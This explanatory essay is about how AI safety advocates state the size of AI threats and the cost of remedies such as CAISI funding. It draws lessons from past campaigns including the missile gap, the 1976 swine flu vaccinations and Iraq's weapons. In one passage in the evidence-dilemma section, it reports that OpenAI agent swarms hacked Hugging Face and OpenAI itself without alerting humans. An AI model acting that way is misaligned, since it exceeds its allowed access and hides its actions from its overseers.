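# How AI safety advocates should state the size of a threat and the cost of a remedy

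## What threat and cost estimates contain, and who uses them

AI safety advocates are the researchers, campaigners and organisations who ask governments to spend money or make rules to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Each request rests on two estimates, which may be unwritten. A threat estimate covers what harm could occur, how large and how likely it is, by when it could occur and under what conditions. A cost estimate covers what a proposed measure would cost, to whom and over what period, compared with not adopting it. Advocates usually have little data for either.

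Take a request for more money for CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models. (By November 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026); most sources use the older one.) An advocate could write:

> AI could end human life. Congress must fund CAISI now.

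Or:

> The newest AI models can carry out large cyberattacks on their own. Weeks after one of them came out, the agency that defends American critical infrastructure still had no access to it. CAISI could test such models and brief other agencies, but it has about $15 million this year. A basic version of that work would cost $26 million a year, and the full version would cost $84 million.

Both texts are modeled on real documents, not quoted from them. The short one follows the statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed that statement. The long one condenses a 2026 budget proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

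The 2023 sentence was deliberately short because it was meant to encourage discussion, which is a different purpose from securing a budget line. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might "open up discussion".

### The parts of a threat estimate

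A full threat estimate has six parts. Here is how the two real documents fill them.

| Part | Question | Extinction statement, 2023 | IFP's request, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happens? | Human extinction | AI models carry out large cyberattacks and the government is unprepared |
| Size | How much harm? | Everyone | No figure |
| Probability | How likely? | None | None |
| Date | By when? | None | Now for cyberattacks; no date for later dangers |
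| Conditions | In what circumstances? | None | CAISI stays too small for its tasks |
| Source | On what grounds? | The standing of the signatories | Two model releases (Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and how federal agencies coped |

The right-hand column has a surprising number of gaps. IFP calls its $84 million "an exceptional return on investment" but gives no figure for the return. It compares the price with that of one F-35 fighter jet and with a little under an hour of the defence budget. These comparisons show that the sum is small, but they don't show that it is well spent, and a careful cost estimate doesn't make up for a vague account of the threat.

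Most of these parts come from engineering. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences, which cover outcome, probability and size. Aven (2010) adds the uncertainties and the background knowledge and assumptions on which a subjective probability depends, which cover conditions and source.

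A probability can't be interpreted without the period it covers. Engineers generally state the chance of an event per unit of time, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. If the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent a year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance over twenty years is about 64 per cent. A 5 per cent chance by the end of the century is a far smaller danger, but a headline that omits the period makes the two look identical.

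### The parts of a cost estimate

The cost of the CAISI request is simple because nearly all of it is public budget, the money a government itself spends. Rules are harder to price. On 10 November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension.

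The public budget here covers the NSA's reviewers and their computers. Compliance cost is the extra money developers would spend because of the review, for instance on staff who assemble the records of training and safety tests. The benefits given up are whatever customers would have done with the model in those 30 or 60 days, including finding and fixing software flaws. Who bears the burden is a separate entry, because taxpayers, developers and customers each carry a share and only some of these groups have lobbyists to represent them.

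The last part is the baseline, which is what would happen without the measure. President Trump's executive order of 2 June already directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for government access of up to 30 days. The bill would add little cost for a developer that would join the framework anyway, and its full cost would fall only on those that would stay out. An estimate of compliance cost that ignores the framework will therefore be too high.

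Even a plain budget request needs this care. IFP's starting figure of $15 million is a $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received over two years. NIST (2026), the standards institute that includes CAISI, starts from $11.0 million and plans $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. So "raise it to $84 million" means an extra $69 million, $73 million or $56 million, depending on whether the starting point is IFP's figure, NIST's current figure or NIST's plan. All three are honest starting points, but an advocate should pick one and say which it is.

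### Alarming, overstated and false

"Alarmist", "exaggerated" and "wrong" are separate complaints about an AI warning, though critics often treat them as the same, and being alarmist is not necessarily a fault.

An alarming claim is a claim that a very bad outcome is possible or likely, and it may be accurate. IFP writes that for more than a year before Claude Mythos came out, people had warned that AI models were approaching the ability to run large cyberattacks by themselves, and that models then arrived that could. IFP was arguing for money when it wrote this, but others had also noticed the trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had already found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations.

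An overstated claim is stronger than the evidence its author had when making it. The Center for AI Safety's press release is a mild example. In its headline, scientists warn of "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The sentence they signed puts extinction from AI among the risks that deserve the world's attention, but does not compare the size of those risks. The headline is defensible as a loose paraphrase, but someone who thought the risk was far smaller than that of nuclear war, and still worth attention, could have signed the sentence in good faith. Someone who presents a hunch as a certainty has overstated the case even if the harm later occurs.

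A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the harm, even if it was reasonable when given. For example, suppose a river authority warns a town each time it has a one-in-five chance of flooding that week. If the authority is right about the odds, about four in five of these warnings will be false alarms. Those false alarms are not mistakes, but the town may still stop listening to the warnings.

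Because the 2023 sentence gives no date, no one can ever say that its time has run out and call it a false alarm. This protects the signatories from embarrassment, but it also means they can never point to a year that went as they predicted.

### One figure, a range, and what nobody knows

A point estimate is a single figure. A range gives a lowest and a highest plausible value. IFP's $26 million and $84 million are two separate point estimates. The first is for a limited centre that runs basic evaluations, and the second is for an equipped centre that carries out every task the administration has assigned to it. IFP gives the cost of the equipped centre as "at least $84 million" in its summary and "up to $84M" in its appendix. The appendix wording probably covers both versions of the centre, but a hostile budget analyst could object that IFP uses the same number as a minimum and a maximum.

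Expected loss combines probability and size: multiply the probability of the harm by the loss if it happens. With invented figures, a cyberattack that has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year and would do $50 billion of damage carries an expected loss of

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million a year.

If the probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the expected loss ranges from $50 million to $2.5 billion a year, a fiftyfold spread that the point estimate of $500 million does not show.

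Multiplying probability by loss also hides how large the loss could be. A 10 per cent chance of losing $5 billion and a 0.01 per cent chance of losing $5 trillion both come to $500 million. A rich country can absorb the smaller loss every few years, but the larger one could wreck it. This is a reason to describe a risk by the whole probability distribution of its outcomes, as Paté-Cornell (2025) does, instead of by one product. She contrasts such figures with qualitative assessments, which call a risk "small" or bigger than some other risk. The 2023 sentence does not include even a qualitative assessment of this kind.

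The ranges for AI are wide mostly because of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance in a process that people understand. A fair die is an example of chance, since everybody knows the odds and more study would not help anyone predict the next roll. Whether an AI model would let a novice make a biological weapon is an example of epistemic uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out, and that it remains hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still holds novices back. The question has a factual answer, and better experiments would bring researchers closer to it. Until then any probability is somebody's judgement, which is why researchers dispute one another's p(doom), the informal name for a person's own probability of an AI catastrophe.

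### What each audience does with the figures

**Legislators and their staff** need a number to put in a bill, and they can arrive at it loosely. A costed proposal can influence the figure when even the bill's sponsor does not know the right sum. CBO's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) covers a bill that authorised $10 million for an AI centre at NIST. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient", proposed $100 million, and withdrew the proposal. "It is not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required," he said. By late November a House AI bill that he had co-written contained $100 million a year for 2027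 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) must by law estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves (CBO, 2026). Its analysts state their assumptions. For one science bill, they assumed that Congress would pass it near the start of fiscal 2027 and appropriate every dollar specified, and that agencies would spend at the pace of similar programmes. The bill authorised $5.3 billion through 2031, of which CBO expected agencies to spend $2.8 billion by then. CBO also compares the costs that a bill imposes on private firms with a threshold, which is $214 million for 2026 (CBO, 2026). These estimates cover costs, so legislators have to get estimates of the size of the threat from someone else.

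**Budget committees** divide a fixed sum among competing claims. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* divides about $81 billion among law enforcement, space exploration, weather satellites, a coming census and much else, including CAISI's parent department. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and 25 other organisations, including IFP and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sent a letter to the committee's House counterpart. They asked for more money for NIST and CAISI but named no funding target and did not estimate the threat. The letter's main theme is American technological leadership. The same circle of advocates has also produced a warning without a cost estimate, and a cost estimate with little support for the size of the threat.

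Appropriators respond to threats that have no cost estimate, but they commit little money. In a financial services bill released on 16 November, senators voiced concern that AI models could exploit unknown software flaws at banks. They directed the Treasury to brief them within 180 days but kept its cybersecurity account at the previous year's $59 million, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. Cost figures can affect when money is released. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Propose $10.4B for VA IT, EHR Modernization* reports that senators would withhold a quarter of the 2027 funds for a veterans' health records system, about $1.03 billion, until the department sends them a report that includes updated lifetime costs.

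**Regulators** use these estimates after a law passes, when an agency has to write the detailed rules. Under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, that agency would be the Commerce Department. Its officials would have to decide which models the rule covers and defend that decision, possibly in court, against companies that had paid for their own cost studies. They can't derive a threshold from a sentence about extinction, so they need the conditions and source of a threat estimate, which speeches leave out. They also need compliance costs with a stated baseline.

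**The public** mostly uses a threat estimate to decide whether the subject deserves attention, and sometimes how to vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from that month's elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Probably few of them had read a cost estimate. Short warnings do reach the public, as they did in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. But the poll doesn't distinguish voters worried about a data center's electricity use from voters worried about extinction, and the two groups want different laws.

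### The evidence dilemma

All four audiences face a timing problem that wording cannot solve. AI systems change quickly, and evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early, on thin evidence, may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may act too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" in a report that drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open which error is worse.

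The dilemma is harder for some threats than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and in cybersecurity, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Extinction is one of those dangers, so the bare warning concerns the outcome for which waiting would do the most harm and the evidence is weakest.

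Evidence also goes out of date. The report covers work published before December 2025, and in it Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. By September 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that swarms of its agents had worked together to hack another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting humans, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. The hacking falls short of the report's definition, but it would still be a poor idea to quote the February judgement to a committee in December without its date.

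Money for testing is an unusual request because it buys evidence. If CAISI's evaluations show that a feared capability is absent, Congress will have spent tens of millions of dollars to learn that, and it can cut the budget the following year. A mandatory review, by contrast, delays releases from the day it takes effect, based on whatever evidence Congress had when it voted.

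## What earlier campaigns gained and lost by their estimates

People were asking governments for money to guard against uncertain dangers long before AI, and the outcomes of many of those requests are now known. The five cases here are an arms build-up, a mass vaccination, a war, a search for asteroids and a plea to prepare for pandemics. They show that advocates have won very large budgets by exaggerating, and have often won little or nothing with sound cost estimates.

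### NSC-68 and the missile gap

In early 1950 Paul Nitze, head of policy planning at the US State Department, led the drafting of NSC-68, a secret paper for the National Security Council. He portrayed the Soviet Union as seeking world domination and urged a rapid build-up of American and allied strength, according to Teaching American History's *NSC 68*.

The evidence was real but general. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic device in 1949, and the Communists had won in China the same year. Nitze thought war was considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. His superior, Secretary of State Dean Acheson, later wrote in his memoir that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'", a line quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. Acheson also conceded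 in the memoir that he and his colleagues may have made their points "clearer than truth", and added that most educators do the same.

NSC-68 did not include a cost estimate, and President Truman asked for one in April 1950. He had not formally approved the paper when war broke out in Korea in June, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, and the enormous build-up came afterwards. So much of the persuasion came from the war. The North Korean attack seemed to confirm Nitze's account of Soviet aims, although Moscow had consented to it and not ordered it. How much of the paper became policy is also debatable. Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on NSC-68* include the view that Washington rearmed in late 1950 but never tried to do more than defend the status quo.

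The next great alarm about Soviet strength came in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik. CIA (1975) dates the start of the "missile gap" controversy to an intelligence estimate from that year, in which analysts judged that the Soviet test programme had an extremely high priority. Forecasts of the Soviet force in 1960 then differed at least fivefold. These figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*:

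| Who and when | Soviet ICBMs in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, late 1957 | 500 |
| CIA forecast, late 1957 | 100 |
| CIA forecast, early 1960 | 36 |
| Actually deployed by the end of 1960 | 2 |

Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, counts four missiles instead of two, which hardly matters next to 500.

Part of the error was that analysts projected how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, and politicians read this as how many it would deploy. The politicians then compared that number with what the United States planned to build. The Defense Department started giving Congress a probable figure only in January 1960. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, points out that American intelligence had neither made this comparison nor published its estimates. It accepts that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it.

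The high estimates suited the Air Force, which stood to gain missiles, and the Democrats, who wanted the White House. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reinforced the claim by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Soon after Kennedy took office, his officials began to back away from the claim. In March 1961, with the gap already in doubt, Kennedy still asked Congress for more money for missiles, and Congress approved it. Better intelligence had disproved the claim by the end of that year. The United States had never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union.

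Neither he nor the Air Force seems to have suffered much for it. According to the Arms Control Association, Washington spent the next three decades trying to close gaps that often turned out not to exist. Even in 1999, when American intelligence published both "could" and "most likely" projections of foreign missile programmes, it put the worst case first. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, sees a "long tradition of overstatement" in such efforts to prepare the public for sacrifice, and gives an example from 1947.

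### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976 the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom had died. The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies from earlier infection. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed what officials did next. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, had asked them for lessons to guide his own decisions.

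By early March the evidence consisted of one death, thirteen sick men and up to 500 recruits who had caught the virus and resisted it, all in one camp. Searches elsewhere in the country and abroad had found no other spread between people. When the CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, while the eminent virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought it very likely. They gave these odds to Neustadt and Fineberg afterwards, but did not debate them at the meeting.

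The estimate then grew as it went up the hierarchy. In a memorandum finished on 13 March, CDC director David Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days later, health secretary David Mathews told the White House budget director of projections that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews had doubled the death toll of the 1918 flu because the population had doubled since then.

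He had also merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some advisers may have had a separate small probability in mind for each. If both were 2 per cent, the chance of another 1918 was

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

If both probabilities were 20 per cent, the combined probability was 4 per cent. Either chance of half a million deaths would have been a good reason to prepare, but Mathews presented the disaster as a certainty.

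In his proposal, Sencer estimated that the programme would cost $134 million, including $100 million for vaccine, and Congress appropriated $135 million. Budget officials suspected that the CDC was overselling the danger, but they had poor contacts among the scientists who had doubts, so they attacked the cost estimate instead, without success. The estimate also left out who would pay if the vaccine injured someone. That problem nearly ended the programme, and Congress had to pass a special law in August to deal with it.

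More than 40 million people received the vaccine in two and a half months, twice as many as in any previous flu season. The pandemic never came. But doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralysing illness, among vaccinated people, and their risk of it seemed to be eleven times higher than normal. The risk was still only about one case per 105,000 people and one death per 2 million. But because there was no swine flu to justify that risk, the government suspended the programme on 16 December, and Sencer lost his job two months later.

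The advisers had raised a reasonable false alarm, but Mathews's note was an overstated claim.

In its next request to Congress, in February 1978, the government asked for $15 million to help states vaccinate people at high risk from ordinary flu. Some members of a Senate health subcommittee scoffed at a programme "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". When Neustadt and Fineberg finished writing, neither the Senate nor the House subcommittee had approved a bill. Besides the ridicule, an overdue report on liability was holding up the House subcommittee.

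They thought the effect on the general public was small, but admitted that nobody had good information on it. The programme's reputation as a "fiasco" was strongest among doctors, journalists, officials and members of Congress, the people the CDC would need next time. Some of the damage could be repaired. When flu of another type broke out in Florida in early 1977, Califano had the evidence debated in front of reporters before he released vaccine for people at high risk. The press praised the decision even though the vaccine included the swine flu component.

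Neustadt and Fineberg's main remedy was to separate decisions that had different deadlines. Manufacturers needed an answer within two weeks so they could order the eggs in which vaccine is grown, but the decision to vaccinate the whole country could have been made later. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government should stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and he got no answer. The government could have made the vaccine, said it needed more information before going further, and named a second outbreak of a given size as the trigger for mass vaccination.

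They also wanted experts to put numbers on each assumption, because when two people give different numbers they have to explain why. Sencer and his superior were proud of having refused to give such numbers. They thought a precise figure based on judgement would mislead laymen. The laymen heard "unknown" instead, and at least one of them took it to mean that the government had to act.

### Iraq's missing weapons

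In 2002 and early 2003 the George W. Bush administration made four main claims about Saddam Hussein: that he was almost impossible to deter, was working with al-Qaeda, was close to acquiring nuclear weapons, and had chemical and biological weapons he could use against Americans. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, found that virtually none of this held up, and that the information needed to refute nearly all of it existed before the Iraq war.

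Kaufmann, a scholar of international relations, needed a way to tell threat inflation from ordinary caution, since a careful analyst may also lean towards the worse case. He counts any of four things as inflation:

- claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case claims on a whole series of questions that have little to do with each other
- a lower standard of proof for evidence that points to the worst case
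- circular arguments, such as inferring the weapons from Saddam's hostile intentions and his hostile intentions from the weapons

The test about unrelated questions is the cleverest because readers can apply it without inside knowledge. An honest analyst who examines several independent questions should find some less worrying than others. An AI safety briefing that presents the gravest view of cyberattacks, biological weapons, unemployment and loss of control would therefore deserve some suspicion, though each claim might still be right.

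The evidence available at the time was mixed on whether Iraq had the weapons, but much clearer that it could be deterred from using them. Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, had written in 2000 that Iraq could never use such weapons because the response would destroy it. In an estimate of October 2002, the intelligence agencies judged that Saddam was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with them. Kaufmann argues that the agencies were not at fault and that officials picked the assessments that suited a policy they had already chosen. This is probably too kind to the agencies, since some of the exaggeration was theirs. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in July 2004 that most of the key judgements in the October estimate were overstated or not supported by the underlying reports.

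Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002, as the administration had asked, and most of the public came to see Iraq as an extreme and immediate threat. Officials had also said that the occupation would be short and cheap, and hardly anyone challenged that cost estimate. Inspectors found no weapons stockpiles after the invasion. By mid-2004, according to Kaufmann, the war's harms included a continuing insurgency, damage to America's reputation and growing support for Islamist groups.

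He gives five reasons for the campaign's success. Leaders can change what a debate is about, and Bush changed this one from containing a regional aggressor to preventing an attack on America. The government controlled the secret intelligence. The presidency carries unusual authority in foreign policy. The press, independent experts and the opposition failed to act as a check. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had created an atmosphere of crisis. Others weigh the causes differently, and *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005) presents the two scholars' competing explanations.

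Syria is the obvious candidate for a later penalty. In August 2013 a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the British government asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle. The government lost by 285 votes to 272. During the debate, Prime Minister David Cameron acknowledged that Iraq had "poisoned" the well of public opinion. In the United States, President Obama asked Congress to authorize a strike, struggled to find votes, and dropped the request when Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Neither the full House nor the full Senate ever voted on the request.

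Cameron's remark is good evidence that Iraq was on people's minds, but weaker evidence that it changed the result. A defeated government has a motive to blame its predecessors, and many opponents accepted that the attack had happened but doubted that missiles would help. The government lost the 2013 vote by only 13, so almost anything could have been decisive, and distrust left over from Iraq plausibly was. That distrust cannot have been a general refusal to believe warnings, because the Commons approved action in Libya by 557 votes to 13 in 2011, eight years after the invasion of Iraq, and air strikes in Syria against Islamic State in 2015.

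### The search for asteroids

In 1992 a workshop convened by NASA at Congress's request proposed a search for asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth. An object more than a kilometre or two across could throw up enough dust to cool the planet and destroy harvests worldwide. The workshop's report to Congress, *The Spaceguard Survey*, was unusually frank about how unlikely such an impact was. Asteroids larger than a kilometre hit the Earth more than 100,000 years apart on average, and the chance that the search would find one threatening the Earth in the next century or two was below 1 per cent.

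The workshop itemised the cost so that anyone could check it. Each telescope would cost $6 million with its building, plus $1 million for detectors and $1 million for computing. Six telescopes came to $48 million, and a coordination centre brought the total to $50 million. NASA put the annual running cost at $8 to $10 million in one passage and $10 to $15 million in another. A table of new NASA spending for each year from 1993 to 2000 adds up to $47 million, assuming that other countries would pay for more than half of the network. In return, the search could cut the risk from impacts by up to 75 per cent over 25 years, because it would give decades of warning in which to deflect a large asteroid.

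Congress adopted the goal but withheld most of the money. NASA never built the six telescopes, and astronomers searched with existing, mostly smaller ones. According to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), Congress directed NASA to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across by 2008, and by 2009 the agency was close to that goal.

The asteroid search survived a false alarm. In March 1998 Brian Marsden of the Minor Planet Center, which tracks asteroids, announced that one called 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and that a collision was not entirely out of the question. Newspapers around the world reported it. Within about a day other astronomers had found the asteroid in photographs from 1990 and calculated that it would miss by nearly a million kilometres. They also showed that the original data had been enough to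 rule out a collision in 2028, so Marsden's warning was overstated when he gave it. NASA still opened an office for near-Earth objects that summer, and both the quick correction and the publicity may have helped.

Better data meanwhile made the threat look smaller. The workshop had assumed about 2,000 asteroids larger than a kilometre. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) estimated that there were about 1,100 near-Earth objects of that size, with one impact every half a million years. The study still recommended more searching, because smaller objects remained largely uncharted. It estimated that the remaining risk would average about 300 casualties a year worldwide from 2008, and that a search costing between $236 million and $397 million could bring this below 30.

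Like any expected loss, that average doesn't show how large a single disaster could be. More than half of the risk comes from tsunamis, for which the team used "casualties" as a stand-in for property damage. Even so, the study contains nearly everything a budget committee could want, including prices and completion dates for several search systems.

The campaign to find smaller near-Earth objects won a law in 2005, when Congress gave NASA a second search mandate, but it won little funding at first. In 2010, according to the National Academies, NASA was spending about $4 million a year on the search, too little to meet the mandate. The budget rose to about $40 million by 2014, according to NASA's inspector general. By then a meteor had exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, but the increase had begun before the explosion.

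### The pandemic report of 2019

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. The board estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. For the world's population at the time, that rate would have come to roughly $8 to $15 billion a year.

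Like Mathews in 1976, the board projected the 1918 pandemic onto the present, but it said that such a pandemic could happen, not that it would. It also drew on the more recent examples of SARS, the 2009 flu pandemic and Ebola. The board gave no annual probability, so a finance minister could not compare its warning with other claims on the same money.

COVID-19 appeared a few months later. No government could have prepared in that time, so the fate of earlier advice is a better test. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that at least 11 high-level panels and commissions had made recommendations on pandemic preparedness since 2009, and that governments never carried out most of them. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is well below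 the board's figure but still comparable to the death toll of a world war.

Being right about the threat did not help much with the next request for funding. Narayanan and Kapoor write that even after COVID, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. They suspect that voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster and not for preparation before it. If so, neither a better cost estimate nor a more frightening opening page would have persuaded governments to act on the 2019 report. Narayanan and Kapoor sympathise with people who therefore want to speak more loudly about AI, but question whether more urgent public warnings lead to better policy.

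### Why the pattern is weak evidence

Acheson, Kennedy and Bush exaggerated and got far more money than the asteroid searchers and the pandemic board, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they got it by exaggerating, and that advocates who want money should do the same.

The biggest problem is that AI safety groups lack the power that several of these campaigners had. Two of Kaufmann's five reasons for the success of the Iraq campaign, control of the intelligence and the authority of the presidency, depended on holding office. Acheson ran the State Department, and Sencer and Mathews were inside the government that approved their programme. The pandemic board could only publish, and an AI safety group is in much the same position. In 1998, when they were out of office, several future members of the Bush administration wrote to President Clinton in favour of removing Saddam. Kaufmann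 notes that the most they obtained was a congressional appropriation of $97 million for an Iraqi exile group.

Events and interest groups also helped some campaigns win funding. The Korean War, Sputnik and the attacks of 2001 each made a general fear concrete just before or after the request for money. The military campaigns had a human enemy to point to, and the missile programmes had the support of an air force and contractors who wanted the money. No comparable lobby promotes defences against asteroids and viruses. Swine flu shows that a natural threat can attract money quickly, but $135 million was a small sum next to the cost of an arms build-up, and Sencer had given the White House two weeks to decide in an election year.

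The choice of cases is another weakness, because all five are well known for how they ended. Anyone who chose the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer instead would come away with a much better opinion of measured scientific warnings. Academic work on threat inflation has a similar weakness. Cavanaugh's *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD* (2007) compares early estimates of the Soviet threat, the escalation in Vietnam and the Iraq war, and in all three the government got its way. Such a comparison can show how inflation works when it succeeds, but it can't show how often it succeeds, because historians rarely study inflated claims that a committee simply ignored. Kaufmann himself says that nobody can predict the future from a single case. Historical cases also never change the wording while keeping the speaker the same, as an experiment can.

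The cases also don't divide neatly into exaggerated and sound estimates. The swine flu proposal was well costed by the standards of its day, but its threat estimate proved wrong. The pandemic board gave a price and a death toll but no probability. The asteroid search is the closest to a pure example of sound costing, and the claim that it "won nothing" was nearly true in 2010 but false by 2014.

The swine flu programme is probably the most useful comparison for an AI safety organisation, even though the programme's sponsors held office. Within two years they had to go back to Congress for a similar purpose and face people who remembered the last request. An organisation that asks for CAISI's budget every year will likewise have to face the consequences of overstating a threat, whereas a president may have left office by then.

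Campaigns are hardest to judge when the money was spent and nothing happened. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent enormous sums on the Y2K problem, repairing software that stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Few serious failures followed. Sceptics point out that countries which had done far less repair work also had few problems. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on computers and received corrected software from abroad. Both sides probably have a point, and the quiet New Year is consistent with either explanation. To tell successful prevention from a false alarm, people need to know what would have failed without the repairs. A good cost estimate already includes that baseline, which is much more convincing if somebody wrote it down beforehand.

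## What experiments show about fear, stated uncertainty and false alarms

In persuasion experiments, researchers give similar people different versions of a message and compare their responses. Most of the relevant experiments concern health, weather or climate, and most participants were students or members of the public.

Psychologists often report the difference between two groups as *d*, which is the gap between their average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

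### Do frightening messages persuade?

On average, messages meant to arouse fear move people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour slightly towards what the messages recommend. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. In each sample, one group received a message meant to arouse fear and a comparison group received less frightening content. The average effect was *d* = 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would be closer to the recommended position than a random person from the comparison group about 58 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect.

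Fear messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures readers that they can carry out the recommended action or that the action will work. The average *d* was 0.43 for messages with such a statement and 0.21 for messages without one. Messages without one still worked on average, although several theories predict that they will fail or even backfire.

The two averages come largely from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Some experiments tested a threat at two levels of efficacy, with varying results. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 samples, of nearly 280 people each, *d* was −0.01 with low efficacy and 0.81 with high efficacy. In Ordoñana and colleagues' two much smaller 2009 samples, the efficacy statement made almost no difference.

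The request "AI could end human life. Congress must fund CAISI now" contains no efficacy statement. Adding that CAISI could test new models and brief other agencies would supply part of one, because Congress would then know what the money would do. The advocate would still need to explain how a briefing helps to stop an attack.

Raising fear above a moderate level seems to add nothing. In 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that the highest level did no better than the moderate one (*d* = −0.05). The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24, so they could not rule out a modest gain or loss from the highest level.

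They also separated severity, which is how bad the harm would be, from susceptibility, which is how exposed the reader is. Messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions but had no reliable effect on behaviour, while messages that stressed both improved all three. Extinction is as severe as a harm can be, and it would affect every reader, but few readers can picture how it would reach them. A cyberattack on hospitals in a senator's state would do less harm, but it is easier to see who would be hurt.

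Messages had a larger effect when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), than when they recommended a repeated one, such as regular exercise (0.21). A vote on a single bill seems closer to a one-time action and an annual budget request closer to a repeated one, though this is only an analogy.

These averages probably overstate how well fear appeals would work in AI policy. Most of the samples were students, and the average effect on them was 0.34, against 0.14 for the general population, although the difference could be due to chance. About four-fifths of the samples concerned health, and only 13 concerned the environment or society. Few experiments described the source of the message in enough detail for Tannenbaum and colleagues to test whether its reputation mattered, which is a serious gap for a lobbying organisation.

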